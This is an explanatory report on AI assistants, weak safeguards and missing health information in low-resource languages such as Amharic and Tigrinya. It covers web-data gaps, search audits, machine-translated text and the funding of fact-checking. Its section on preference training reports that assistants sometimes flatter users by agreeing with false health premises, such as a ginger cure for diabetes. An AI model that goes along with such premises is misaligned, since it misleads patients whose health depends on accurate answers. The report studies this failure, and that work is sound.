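# AI Assistants, Weak Safeguards and Missing Health Information in Low-Resource Languages

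## Low-resource languages, information gaps and AI safeguards

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions using large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Many people now ask them about health, some in languages where a web search finds little that a doctor would endorse. The assistants can write in many of these languages, but developers and researchers have done most of their safety work in English, and fact-checkers and platform moderators are scarce outside the major languages. Wrong answers may therefore be more common in other languages and less likely to be corrected. Even so, an assistant may give better information about, say, diabetes than anything else a person could find in their own language. How it handles a question that already contains a mistake matters a lot, because an assistant that agrees too readily will confirm the mistake.

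### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few language tools, however many people speak it. Researchers commonly class Amharic, an Ethiopian language with about 57 million speakers, as low-resource. Finnish has about 5 million speakers, but *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021), by a native speaker of Finnish, rejects the label for it and criticizes the field for using the term without thresholds for speakers or data.

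The mismatch is clear in counts of web pages. Common Crawl is a free archive of the web that many developers use as a source of training text. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a secondary compilation of the archive's 2026 statistics, puts Amharic at 0.0046% of pages, roughly one in 22,000. That figure is probably somewhat low. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that Common Crawl likely undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts and gives the example of Tigrinya, which shares its script with Amharic. Even if Amharic's true share were ten times higher, it would still be less than 0.05% of pages.

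*AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages, lists each language's number of speakers and the amount of text it has in MADLAD, another large web collection. The last column below shows the ratio of the two.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Web text (MB) | MB per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 71–106 | 2,400 | 23–34 |
| Hausa | 77 | 630 | 8 |
| Amharic | 57 | 509 | 9 |
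| Yoruba | 46 | 239 | 5 |

Hausa has about a quarter as much text as Swahili, though the two have broadly similar numbers of speakers. The gap is wider between some other languages. OBDILCI (2026), an observatory of languages on the internet, found impressive vitality online for Basque and Catalan but no presence at all for Lingala, which has 40 million speakers.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers and found no agreed definition of "low-resource". The papers pointed to political and economic history, a shortage of people and devices, missing data and software, and how much say a community has over the technology built for it. Even papers that defined the term by data often meant different kinds of data. The distinction matters for health questions because a language can lack pages for people to read, labelled examples for training a safety filter,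 or both. Amharic is low-resource despite being one of the better-studied languages in Africa. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) counted 204 papers on Amharic against 84 on Yoruba, and found only a weak link between a language's number of speakers and its number of publications.

Researchers sort languages into resource tiers, usually high-resource, low-resource and zero-shot (almost absent from a model's training text). *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020) proposed a finer scale of six classes, from "Left-Behinds" (0) to "Winners" (5). According to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), Afrikaans is the only African language in class 3 on that scale, and the rest, including Swahili, are in classes 0 to 2.

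A language's tier can depend on what the tiers are for. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) assessed which African languages are ready to be included in AI safety tests, based on web text, translation quality, speaker numbers and national AI policy. It placed Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba among 15 "fully ready" languages and Tigrinya among 33 "emerging" ones. Most of the continent's more than 2,000 languages fell into the bottom group, which needs foundational support. "Fully ready" means that researchers have enough to build a test with, not that assistants are safe in the language.

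### Information gaps and data voids

An information gap is a lack of reliable, findable information on a subject in a given language. *Into the Void* (Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to health, including both cases where verified information does not exist and cases where it exists but the community cannot access it. For example, a good English leaflet about cervical cancer does not close the gap for someone who reads only Tigrinya.

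A data void is narrower and concerns a particular search. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, applied it to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Poor or manipulative content then fills the results, partly because of how search engines work. As danah boyd later put it in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, search engines at the time never told users that there was too little information. They returned something, anything. (Google used "information gap" as its own name for data voids, but the two are worth keeping apart.)

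Golebiewski and boyd described five situations that produce voids:

- breaking news, before reporters have published anything solid
- new terms that manipulators invent and surround with their own material
- outdated terms that writers have dropped and searchers still use
- fragmented concepts, where different groups use different words and so see different results
- disturbing or fraught queries that have always returned bad results

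In English, which has plenty of web content, these gaps are mostly exceptions. In a low-resource language, they can appear for ordinary queries, such as the name of a common disease, without anyone manipulating the results. Nigatu and colleagues use the term "data horizon" for the point at which results degrade because of thin content and poor language handling, before anyone tries to exploit them. Their audit of Amharic and Tigrinya searches found many natural remedies and a good deal of religious content.

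When a language has little text online, a few publishers can also make up an unusually large share of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced state media pages in FineWeb-2, a web collection for training multilingual models. State outlets supplied 6.5% of the Amharic pages and 7.0% of the Hausa pages, compared with 1.0% of the Russian pages, although differences in how pages were gathered and filtered may explain part of the gap. The Global Voices opinion piece *Lost in translation* (2026) describes another problem, in which error-filled machine translations stay online and become training data for later models.

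Unlike a search engine, an AI assistant can in principle take what it learned from English text and state it in Amharic. How well it does this depends on its training.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers build an assistant in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in an enormous amount of text. Each wrong prediction slightly changes the model's internal numbers. The model learns grammar, facts and common misconceptions this way, roughly in proportion to how often they appear in the text.

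Most developers do not publish the mix of languages in their models' training text. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having downloadable models generate 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt and identifying the language of every passage. For Llama 2, the estimates ranked languages in much the same order as the published mix (correlations of 0.77 and 0.80). English made up 43.0% of a Common Crawl sample, but an estimated 92.3% of the training text of Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. All languages outside Common Crawl's top ten together made up 15.3% of the sample, but an estimated 1.7% of Llama 3.1's training text. These were small models, and the mix used to train the leading commercial assistants remains unknown.

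A large share of English in the training data does not necessarily harm other languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models on 30 languages with varying amounts of English, and prediction errors in the other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%. The scarcity of data in those languages is probably the bigger problem. Takase and Honda found that scores on Japanese versions of general tests, such as school mathematics, rose with a model's total training, whereas scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese. By analogy, an assistant might transfer general medical knowledge from English fairly well but not know a local remedy or the everyday name for an illness.

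The model that comes out of pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The next stage, preference training, shapes it into an assistant:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. From many such choices, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, as a numerical score.
4. Developers adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely, while holding it close to where it started.

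This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It makes assistants more helpful, but it can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters in comparison data from the AI company Anthropic were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

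Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developers push, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For a question with a mistaken belief in it, the answers divide into those that agree and those that correct. A little algebra then gives:

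odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers ÷ average of e^(βr) over correcting answers)

If raters tend to reward agreement, the ratio exceeds one and sycophancy grows, but it shrinks if they tend to reward correction. Preference training therefore does not make every model more sycophantic on every question. To measure how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with a user's wrong belief added, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

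Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the misconception and think the agreeing answer is right. The second possibility, which Shapira and colleagues offer as a conjecture, is worrying when false health beliefs are widespread in a community.

The formula implies that the reward has little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with falsehoods before training. In an invented example where the ratio is two, a model that starts out agreeing 2% of the time ends at about 4%, and one that starts at 20% ends at 33%. If a model is less confident about facts in Amharic than in English, the same bias among raters would therefore do more damage in Amharic. This is plausible but needs testing, because the experiments used English question sets and a reward model may score Amharic answers so erratically that the ratio differs.

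English dominates preference training as well. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the supply of human comparisons as severely unequal across languages. More generally, English accounts for 57.4% by volume of the datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face but 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). One common workaround uses the model's English answers as the standard for choosing good and bad answers in other languages. *CM-Align* (2025) argues that some of those English answers are poor and mislead the training. A model's habit of agreeing with users in English could presumably spread to other languages in the same way.

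### Safeguards and three kinds of failure

A safeguard is anything that makes a harmful answer less likely or less damaging. Several kinds appear repeatedly in the evidence, and how well each works in a language depends on what is available in that language.

- Safety training teaches the model refusal, which means declining a request that its developers treat as harmful. It needs examples that carry over to the user's language.
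- A guard model is a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers for harmful content. Code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages in one message, can make its job harder, and it is hardly exotic in medicine: speakers of Amharic and Tigrinya sometimes use the English name of a disease.
- Retrieval grounding supplies the model with trusted documents at the moment it answers. Somebody has to have written those documents, or the system has to work across languages.
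- Escalation passes the conversation to a qualified person, who has to speak the language and be available.
- Fact-checkers and moderators work outside the assistant. Some fact-checkers run a tipline, a messaging number to which people send doubtful claims. They can correct only what reaches them, and an answer in a private chat usually does not unless the user forwards it.

Which of these helps depends on what went wrong, and three different failures can look alike in a transcript.

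An assistant may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. If someone asks whether ginger cures diabetes, without hinting at what they believe, and the assistant wrongly says yes, the error has nothing to do with how readily it agrees with users. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this failure has two sources. The study put 100 questions on demographic and health statistics to eight models in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, asking each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English the models averaged 49–50% on the two Western countries and 20% on Nigeria, so most of the Nigerian facts were missing in every language. Letting the models answer Yoruba questions in English recovered only 1.9 points.

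Yet language still affected accuracy on facts the models had learned. Accuracy on British and American questions was 22–24 points lower in Yoruba than in English. The drop was only 9 points on Nigerian questions, where accuracy in English was already lower. Accuracy on general medical questions probably falls much as it did on the British and American ones, since English text covers this material heavily too. The benchmark is a demanding and rather narrow measure of model knowledge, because it tests exact official figures and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one survey report.

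The assistant may instead agree with a false premise, an untrue claim that the question takes for granted, as in "How much ginger should I take to cure my diabetes?" If it recommends a dose here but says that ginger does not cure diabetes when asked neutrally, it has the right information but goes along with the user's false claim. Testers can distinguish this failure from a lack of information by asking both versions of the question. They also have to separate tone from agreement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a model can be polite or admit uncertainty without endorsing the premise, and that a crude agreement score will confuse these with agreement.

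Complying with a harmful request is a separate failure, in which the user asks for something the assistant ought to decline, such as a post urging diabetics to throw away their insulin. Refusal training and guard models target this failure. They may not help with the ginger question, which comes from a worried patient and shows no sign of bad intent. Declining to answer it would not help the patient much either. A good response corrects the premise and then addresses the diabetes. A model can therefore pass a refusal test in a language and still harm users in that language by agreeing with a false premise.

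### Amplification or filling

The evidence bears on two hypotheses about how AI assistants affect the information gap overall. The amplification hypothesis is that assistants widen the gap because they endorse more false beliefs in low-resource languages, where fewer people can correct the errors, and these two problems compound each other. The filling hypothesis is that assistants narrow the gap because their answers, though worse than in English, are still better than what people would otherwise find.

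An example with invented figures shows how error rates and correction rates combine. Suppose users ask an assistant 1,000 health questions, each with a false premise. In English, the assistant agrees with 5% of the premises, and users later receive a correction for 60% of those errors. In the low-resource language, it agrees with 15%, and users receive a correction for only 10% of the errors. Searching in that language without the assistant would have confirmed 30% of the premises, with the same 10% correction rate.

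| Source of the answer (invented figures) | Errors | Later corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, English | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Assistant, low-resource language | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| Search alone, low-resource language | 300 | 30 | 270 |

The assistant makes three times as many errors in the low-resource language as in English, and each error is 2.25 times as likely to go uncorrected (90% against 40%). The result is 6.75 times as many uncorrected errors, a simple example of the amplification hypothesis. But the assistant also leaves half as many errors as search. A developer comparing languages would correctly see a serious safety failure in these figures, and a health ministry comparing sources of information might reasonably recommend the product based on the same figures.

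The comparison depends on what the assistant replaces. If people would otherwise have asked a nurse who confirmed 5% of the false premises, with the same 10% corrected, 45 errors would have remained, and using the assistant instead would triple that number. Correction rates matter less in this example. Even if no one corrected the answers people got in private chats, the assistant would leave 150 errors, still far fewer than search. The volume of questions could matter more. An assistant is easy to ask, and if people asked it 2,000 such questions where they would have searched for 1,000, the number of uncorrected errors would return to 270, though there would also be many more false beliefs that the assistant did not confirm.

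## Audits of the health information people can find

How much an assistant could help depends on what people find without one. For Amharic and Tigrinya, the most detailed evidence comes from the audit by Nigatu and colleagues, who searched YouTube and TikTok for health information in both languages. Many people now use these video platforms as search engines.

### What Amharic and Tigrinya searches return

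The researchers picked 35 diseases and health conditions common in Ethiopia and Eritrea, including tuberculosis, diabetes, cervical cancer and depression. (The categories in the paper's table add up to 38, perhaps because some conditions fall into two.) A native speaker of each language then wrote questions about how to prevent, recognize, treat and cure them. The questions for each condition came in several versions, because spellings vary and some diseases have both a local name and a borrowed English one. In total, there were 219 queries in Amharic and 246 in Tigrinya.

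On YouTube, the team took the top ten results for each query, which gave 1,560 different videos from 728 channels. If every query returned ten results, each video appeared about three times on average, partly because the queries overlapped. TikTok's research tool accepts keywords rather than questions, so the team searched there only for the names of conditions. This gave 397 videos from October to December 2024, from creators in Ethiopia and, to include the diaspora, the United States, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

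The researchers analyzed the titles and descriptions with topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They also watched 50 of the most-viewed videos, 40 from YouTube and 10 from TikTok, and assessed how recent each one's information was, whether it cited sources, who had made it and why.

Some searches returned videos in the wrong language. An Amharic search for the symptoms of chlamydia brought up a video in Arabic, and a Tigrinya search for the symptoms of measles brought up an Arabic video about gonorrhea. Food remedies were prominent on both TikTok and YouTube. "Ginger", "rosemary" and "lemon juice" stood out in the TikTok text, while YouTube videos tended to cover diet more generally.

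Mental health searches often returned religious videos. For all but three of the mental health queries, the most-viewed video was religious, though the close reading included only about ten mental health videos. A query about medications for anxiety returned a prayer video that lasted an hour and 34 minutes, had 1.8 million views and contained no information about medication. Nigatu and colleagues do not dismiss religious support for mental illness, and one of the religious speakers said they did not oppose medical help.

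Only two of the YouTube videos cited their sources, and none of the TikTok videos did. Neither platform had verified any of the creators as a medical source. The researchers followed links to the creators' other accounts and confirmed that five creators were doctors. The lack of verification is only weak evidence that the other creators are unqualified, because YouTube accepts applications from individual health professionals in only about ten countries, which do not include Ethiopia or Eritrea. Viewers therefore have no easy way to tell an Ethiopian doctor from someone selling a supplement. Two accounts advertised supplements from their owners' companies, and one doctor warned viewers about impostors who used the doctor's image to take money for medicine.

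The audit shows how trustworthy the videos looked, but not how often they were medically wrong. The researchers considered most of the 50 videos fact-based, but they applied that term to natural remedies as well as lists of symptoms, and they did not report a count of false claims. Only one researcher assessed each video, so the audit could not show how often two would have agreed. For the larger set of 1,560 videos, the researchers illustrated patterns with prominent words and examples but did not say how many videos fit each pattern.

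The view counts are also easy to misread. The prayer video had 1.8 million views, but most viewers were probably not looking for anxiety medication. The researchers did not ask viewers what they believed or did afterwards. They covered two languages and two platforms, leaving out ordinary web search and Telegram, a messaging app popular in Ethiopia. They also did not run the same queries in English, so it is unclear how much of the pattern is due to language.

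Comparing search with an assistant requires knowing how often an Amharic search confirms a false health belief. That figure is missing for now, but a panel of clinicians could estimate it by assessing the claims in the same videos.

### Five reasons for mismatched results

Nigatu and colleagues found five situations in which the results did not match the query. They ordered the situations by how much human manipulation was involved, starting with none.

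- Borrowed medical terms: some diseases go by an English or scientific name spelled in the local script. A search for HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer, returned videos about computer problems and acid reflux.
- Similar medical terms: anemia in Amharic is "dem manes", literally "blood decline", and blood pressure is "dem bezat". People who searched for the first got videos about the second.
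- Sensitive conditions: an Amharic search for a syphilis cure repeatedly returned videos in Arabic and English, and Tigrinya searches about preventing HIV returned Amharic ones. The researchers suspect that creators avoid taboo subjects.
- Critical conditions: searches about cancer and diabetes led mostly to natural cures. One about curing breast cancer returned videos that promised a fruit able to kill the disease within minutes.
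- Non-medical terms: creators add popular but irrelevant hashtags to attract traffic. A meningitis query returned a video about the evil eye, with television shows and politicians named in its description.

The hashtag problem should affect an assistant less, since it does not rank videos. An assistant could still confuse anemia with blood pressure, and the mistake might be harder to notice. Viewers can usually see that a video is about another illness, but an assistant might present advice about blood pressure as advice about anemia.

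The cancer searches most resemble sycophancy. Someone who searches for a quick cure gets a video promoting one, much as an assistant may accept the premise of a leading question. The person who made the video made the false claim, though, and the search engine showed it to someone hoping to hear it.

### Data horizons and data voids

Nigatu and colleagues trace the data horizon, the stage at which results deteriorate before anyone exploits them, to five constraints:

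- little digital text in the language
- a subject in which mistakes are dangerous
- no working way to verify creators
- platforms built for socializing that people use for search
- a cultural setting that the platform handles badly

The term draws attention to failures that nobody caused deliberately. The anemia results, for example, were not the work of manipulators, and improving them would require better handling of Amharic vocabulary. Nigatu and colleagues also argue that people usually discover data voids only after the voids have done harm, but can look for the constraints behind a horizon beforehand.

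But most of this fits the older idea of a data void. Golebiewski and boyd's definition does not require a manipulator, and outdated terms or fragmented concepts can produce bad results without one. The horizon is also hard to locate, because the audit sets no level of relevance or credibility at which a query crosses it. A single snapshot cannot show that horizons later become voids. Irrelevant hashtags are one of the five reasons for mismatched results, but they are deliberate manipulation, which by the paper's definition should start only after the horizon.

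The concept is more useful as a checklist than as the name of a separate phenomenon. A health ministry could measure it by running the same few hundred queries every month and counting how many of the top ten results for each are in the right language and about the right disease. Any query with fewer than, say, five such results would need attention, whether or not someone was exploiting the gap.

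### Health searches in 54 African countries

*Using Search Queries to Understand Health Information Needs in Africa* (Abebe, Hill and colleagues, 2018) suggests that language explains only part of the trouble with natural remedies. The researchers analyzed Bing searches from all 54 African countries between January 2016 and June 2017 that contained the English names of HIV/AIDS, malaria or tuberculosis, and used topic modeling to group them by subject.

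Natural cures made up 0.74% of the HIV searches, close to the 0.85% for a topic on drugs. Other topics included symptoms, breastfeeding and stigma. Countries with more HIV also tended to have a larger share of searches about stigma (a correlation of 0.47), which people may be reluctant to discuss in a survey. Some of the queries would make good test questions for an assistant, such as the open question "Does moringa seed cure tb" and the phrase "pawpaw leave malaria remedy", which presupposes that the remedy exists.

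To judge what people found, the team took the 30 queries most typical of each HIV topic and looked at the top link for each query. Three assistants with graduate training in medicine or public health rated the pages from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy and objectivity.

| Topic of the HIV search | Average quality of the top link (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Breastfeeding | 4.36 |
| Stigma | 4.22 |
| Drugs | 3.99 |
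| Natural cures | 1.45 |

People who searched for natural cures also clicked on fewer links and spent less time on the results. Abebe and colleagues could not tell whether these people found the pages useless or quickly found what they wanted.

All the searches used English disease names, so many were probably in English, yet the pages about natural cures were still poor. The subject, and not only the language, may therefore explain some of what the Amharic and Tigrinya audit found. Health authorities write less about natural cures than about drugs, even in English. When Abebe and colleagues ran the same queries on the World Health Organization's website, they got an average of about 46,600 pages for natural cures and 305,500 for drugs. The counts are rough, because a page can match the words in a query without answering it.

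If the gap exists in English too, an assistant that carries its English knowledge into Amharic may carry the gap with it.

The ratings are out of date because search engines have changed a great deal since 2017. The English filter also left out many searches in African languages, and Bing's users were not typical of the population. The study does show that a company with access to search logs can find out which remedies people ask about and how good the answers are.

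### Writing Wikipedia in Ethiopian languages

Volunteers could fill some of these gaps on Wikipedia, which also matters to assistants because developers train models on it. Nigatu, Canny and Chasins (2024), in *Low-resourced Languages and Online Knowledge Repositories*, studied why so few people do so in Amharic, Tigrinya and Afan Oromo, another major Ethiopian language. Official statistics at the time showed the following:

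| Wikipedia edition | Articles | Active editors |
|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 304 | 0 |
| Afan Oromo | 1,048 | 2 |
| Amharic | 15,039 | 7 |
| Arabic | 653,195 | 823 |
| English | 5,779,516 | 30,205 |

The Amharic edition contains even less information than its article count suggests. Thousands of its articles are stubs about individual years, with two or three for the same year under different spellings.

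The researchers read the editors' forum discussions in all three languages. They then watched 14 novices, ten of whom had never contributed to Wikipedia, try to write an article. Those who wrote in the Ge'ez script on a Latin keyboard typed slowly, and one participant needed three keys for a single letter. Five of the 14 got a "permission denied" message because they were using virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around blocks on services such as Telegram. Four of the five lost their internet connection when they tried turning the VPN off.

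Finding sources to cite was a deeper problem. Some existed only as printed books, and participants said that local researchers collect data in Amharic or Tigrinya and then publish in English. One participant had submitted an article about a famous Ethiopian to the English edition, but editors rejected it because they could not read its Amharic sources. Another spent the session searching for material on a town in Tigray and gave up. A volunteer writing about diabetes in Tigrinya would probably face the same shortage, although the study was not about health.

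Several novices tried machine translation as a shortcut. One translated an English article about Gumaa, an Oromo practice for settling conflicts after a homicide, and got a phrase that means "death institution". Another got an Amharic sentence in which a historical ruler married his own daughter; in the original, he married someone else's. Both novices could see the mistakes because they knew the language. According to Wikipedia's guidance on translation, publishing unedited machine translation is worse than having no article.

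### Machine-translated text as training data

When people publish such translations anyway, they may add to the bad text used to train the next models, which can then produce more bad translations. Researchers have measured some steps in this cycle and inferred the others.

The publication of machine-written articles is well documented. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, compared Wikipedia articles about the same 150 concepts in 20 languages. Swahili had usable articles on only 106 of them, the fewest of any edition. Chen flagged 44 of these (41.5%) as the work of bots or translation tools, compared with 13.3% across all editions. Some of the 44 may be accurate, since the flag only records how an article was produced. Machine-written articles also long predate today's assistants. Lsjbot, a simple program that did not use a language model, wrote most of the Cebuano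 and Waray editions.

DW's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) reports that error-ridden AI text flooded the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. In 2025 its only editor asked for it to be closed, partly because of "the risk of harm to the Greenlandic language". Another difficulty was that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. A larger community might have deleted the bad pages as they appeared.

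The main evidence for the wider web is *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), which grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages by matching translations. A translated sentence in the ten languages with the least data existed in an average of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most data. Sentences that existed in eight or more languages also had a lower automatic quality score than those in only two (68.3 against 74.5).

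The researchers inferred from this that machines had produced most of the translations shared across many languages, and therefore much of the web in smaller languages. The inference is reasonable, since few human translators would put a short piece of advice for boat owners into eight languages. But the quality scores come from English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and Thompson and colleagues could not calculate the translated share of all text for the 36 smallest languages in their set, where it matters most. Their web pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, before the current assistants existed, so the machine-made share could be much higher today. The finding does not extend to languages that translation tools did not support.

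Developers could filter such text out, but it is hard to recognize. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, asked three leading models from 2025 to tell human translations from machine ones. Without examples to learn from, the models caught between 14% and 46% of the machine-translated Swahili, depending on the model and the test. In one test, GPT-5 flagged 14% of the machine translations and 25% of the human ones, so a filter based on its answers would have removed more human translations than machine ones.

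Classifiers that the researchers trained for the task did much better on familiar material, but they caught far less when the text came from an unfamiliar translation system or, in English and Spanish, from a medical source. Longer passages were easier to detect, and the general-purpose models also detected poor translations more easily. A filter might therefore remove some of the worst text but let through a fluent page that gives the wrong dose.

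The data used to build translation systems may add to the problem. Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages* that training data for Afan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrinya contain a lot of political and religious text, whereas the standard tests focus on news, health and sports. A system may therefore have been trained on little health writing before someone uses it to translate a leaflet. More data did not solve this, and toxic depictions of women were most prominent in the language with the largest dataset.

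The last step of the loop, in which bad translations make new models worse, has the least support. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without the machine-translated text. Thompson and colleagues expect such text to make models less fluent and cause more hallucinations, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Their data also give some reason to doubt that the translated text is especially full of medical myths. In a sample of 10,000 English sentences, those about beauty, fitness and health made up 6.5% of the sentences that existed in two languages and 6.4% of those in eight or more. The share classed as conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% to 40.1% between the same two groups. If smaller languages follow this pattern, the translations are more likely to make a model worse at Amharic or Swahili in general than to teach it specific false cures.

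## Counts, interviews and case reports on fact-checking and moderation

The amplification hypothesis assumes that false health claims are less likely to be corrected in a low-resource language than in English. Most of the evidence for this is indirect. Counts of fact-checkers measure capacity, and interviews can explain how moderation goes wrong, but neither shows how often false claims go uncorrected.

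### How many fact-checkers there are

*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects on June 1, working in 116 countries and 70 languages. It was compiled for the Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked the field since 2014. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped posting, the first time closures outnumbered openings by three to one. The total is only about 6% below its 2024 peak of 464 and more than double the 2016 figure. Africa lost a handful of projects in 2025, but new ones started in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan.

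The 70 languages in the census are about 1% of the world's roughly 7,000. The census counts projects rather than articles and gives no breakdown by language, so a language counts as much as English even if it has only one small newsroom, which may publish in it only occasionally. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), based on a survey of 141 organizations in 71 countries, found that 35.8% published regularly in more than one language in 2025 and another 24.8% did so occasionally. More than a third had five or fewer full-time employees.

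If a team checks ten claims a month in English and translates one of them into Tigrinya, Tigrinya could appear on the list with 12 checks a year, perhaps two or three of them about health. Counting the health checks published each year in each language would be more useful, and researchers could do this from the fact-checkers' websites.

### Less money for fact-checking

Many fact-checkers depend on technology companies for income. According to the International Fact-Checking Network, Meta's fact-checking program supplied an average of 34.3% of revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024. TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. The exact size of these drops is uncertain because the 2025 averages for all revenue sources add up to about 128%, so they cannot all be shares of the same total.

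In the same survey, however, 45.3% of organizations also reported a fall in revenue, 38.3% reported cutting full-time staff, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. The end of USAID, the US government's aid agency, also reduced spending on media in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The share of organizations that checked public health claims fell from 95.6% to 86.1%, although the share fell for every other topic too. The share publishing in more than one language has so far risen despite lower revenue, from 52.5% to 60.6%. AI translation, which 55.5% of organizations used, may have helped, but 36.5% named poor support for languages other than English as an obstacle to using AI.

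Fact-checks can also reach people through assistants. Most of the organizations (62.8%) do not block AI companies from collecting their pages, so an article debunking a diabetes cure could end up in a model's training text or in the documents it retrieves. A small number of fact-checks could then reach many more people than they do on a newsroom's own website, but only for claims that someone has already checked.

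### Meta's program and community notes

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, pays outside fact-checkers to rate posts. It labels posts rated false and may show them to fewer people. In January 2025 it announced that it was replacing this program in the United States with community notes, which are corrections written by ordinary users and do not reduce a post's reach. Other users rate each note, and Meta publishes it only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

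Meta's fact-checking program continues outside the United States. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cites media reports that the company renewed its contracts for 2026 at reduced funding. In a report on its European services, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating its practices there.

Meta's fact-checking program looks least secure in Latin America. In September 2026, Meta began testing community notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries. It hopes the notes will eventually replace the program there but has given no date, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Loupia (2026) reported in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* that the public cannot see the notes during the test and that fact-checking continues.

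The Oversight Board had advised Meta to delay community notes in countries where it could not adequately represent the languages people use. At the time, the system worked in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. The Latin American test includes Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador, where many people speak Quechua, a group of Indigenous languages with about 10 million speakers.

Notes need people to write and rate them, so adding Quechua to the language menu would not be enough. Meta said in September 2025 that it published only about 6% of proposed notes. On X, whose system Meta adapted, one study found that 8.3% of proposed notes were published, with an average delay of 26 hours. A language with few contributors would have fewer notes and raters, and its notes might rarely reach the agreement required for publication.

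Even in English, many claims that professional fact-checkers review seem to get no community note. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Some of the Instagram posts without a note made false claims about children's vaccines.

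Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the old US program. Both figures could be right, since users may prefer to write notes about other subjects. But participation is low. Mündges (2026) calculated in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that 1.4 million contributors had produced an average of 0.036 published notes each. If few health claims get notes in Meta's home market, even fewer probably would in Quechua.

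Professional fact-checking also leaves large gaps. The Oversight Board found in an earlier opinion that fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues. Community notes might be the only corrections available in languages that have no professional fact-checkers. But people who write notes often cite fact-checkers' articles, so notes are not really a substitute for fact-checking, and cutting its funding could weaken both.

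### Moderation in four languages

Platforms also remove posts that break their rules. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares how this works in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. The researchers spent 18 months on the study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights organization. They interviewed 69 people, including moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. They also held five focus groups in the Maghreb and four roundtables with 39 language technology specialists.

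| Language | Who reviews the posts | Users reporting a removal or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Arabic speakers who also cover other countries' dialects | 41% |
| Swahili | Mostly Kenyans, who also review posts from English-speaking countries | 22% |
| Tamil | People hired for their English, who may see only a machine translation | 58% |
| Quechua | A few Quechua speakers, who also review Spanish posts | 42% |

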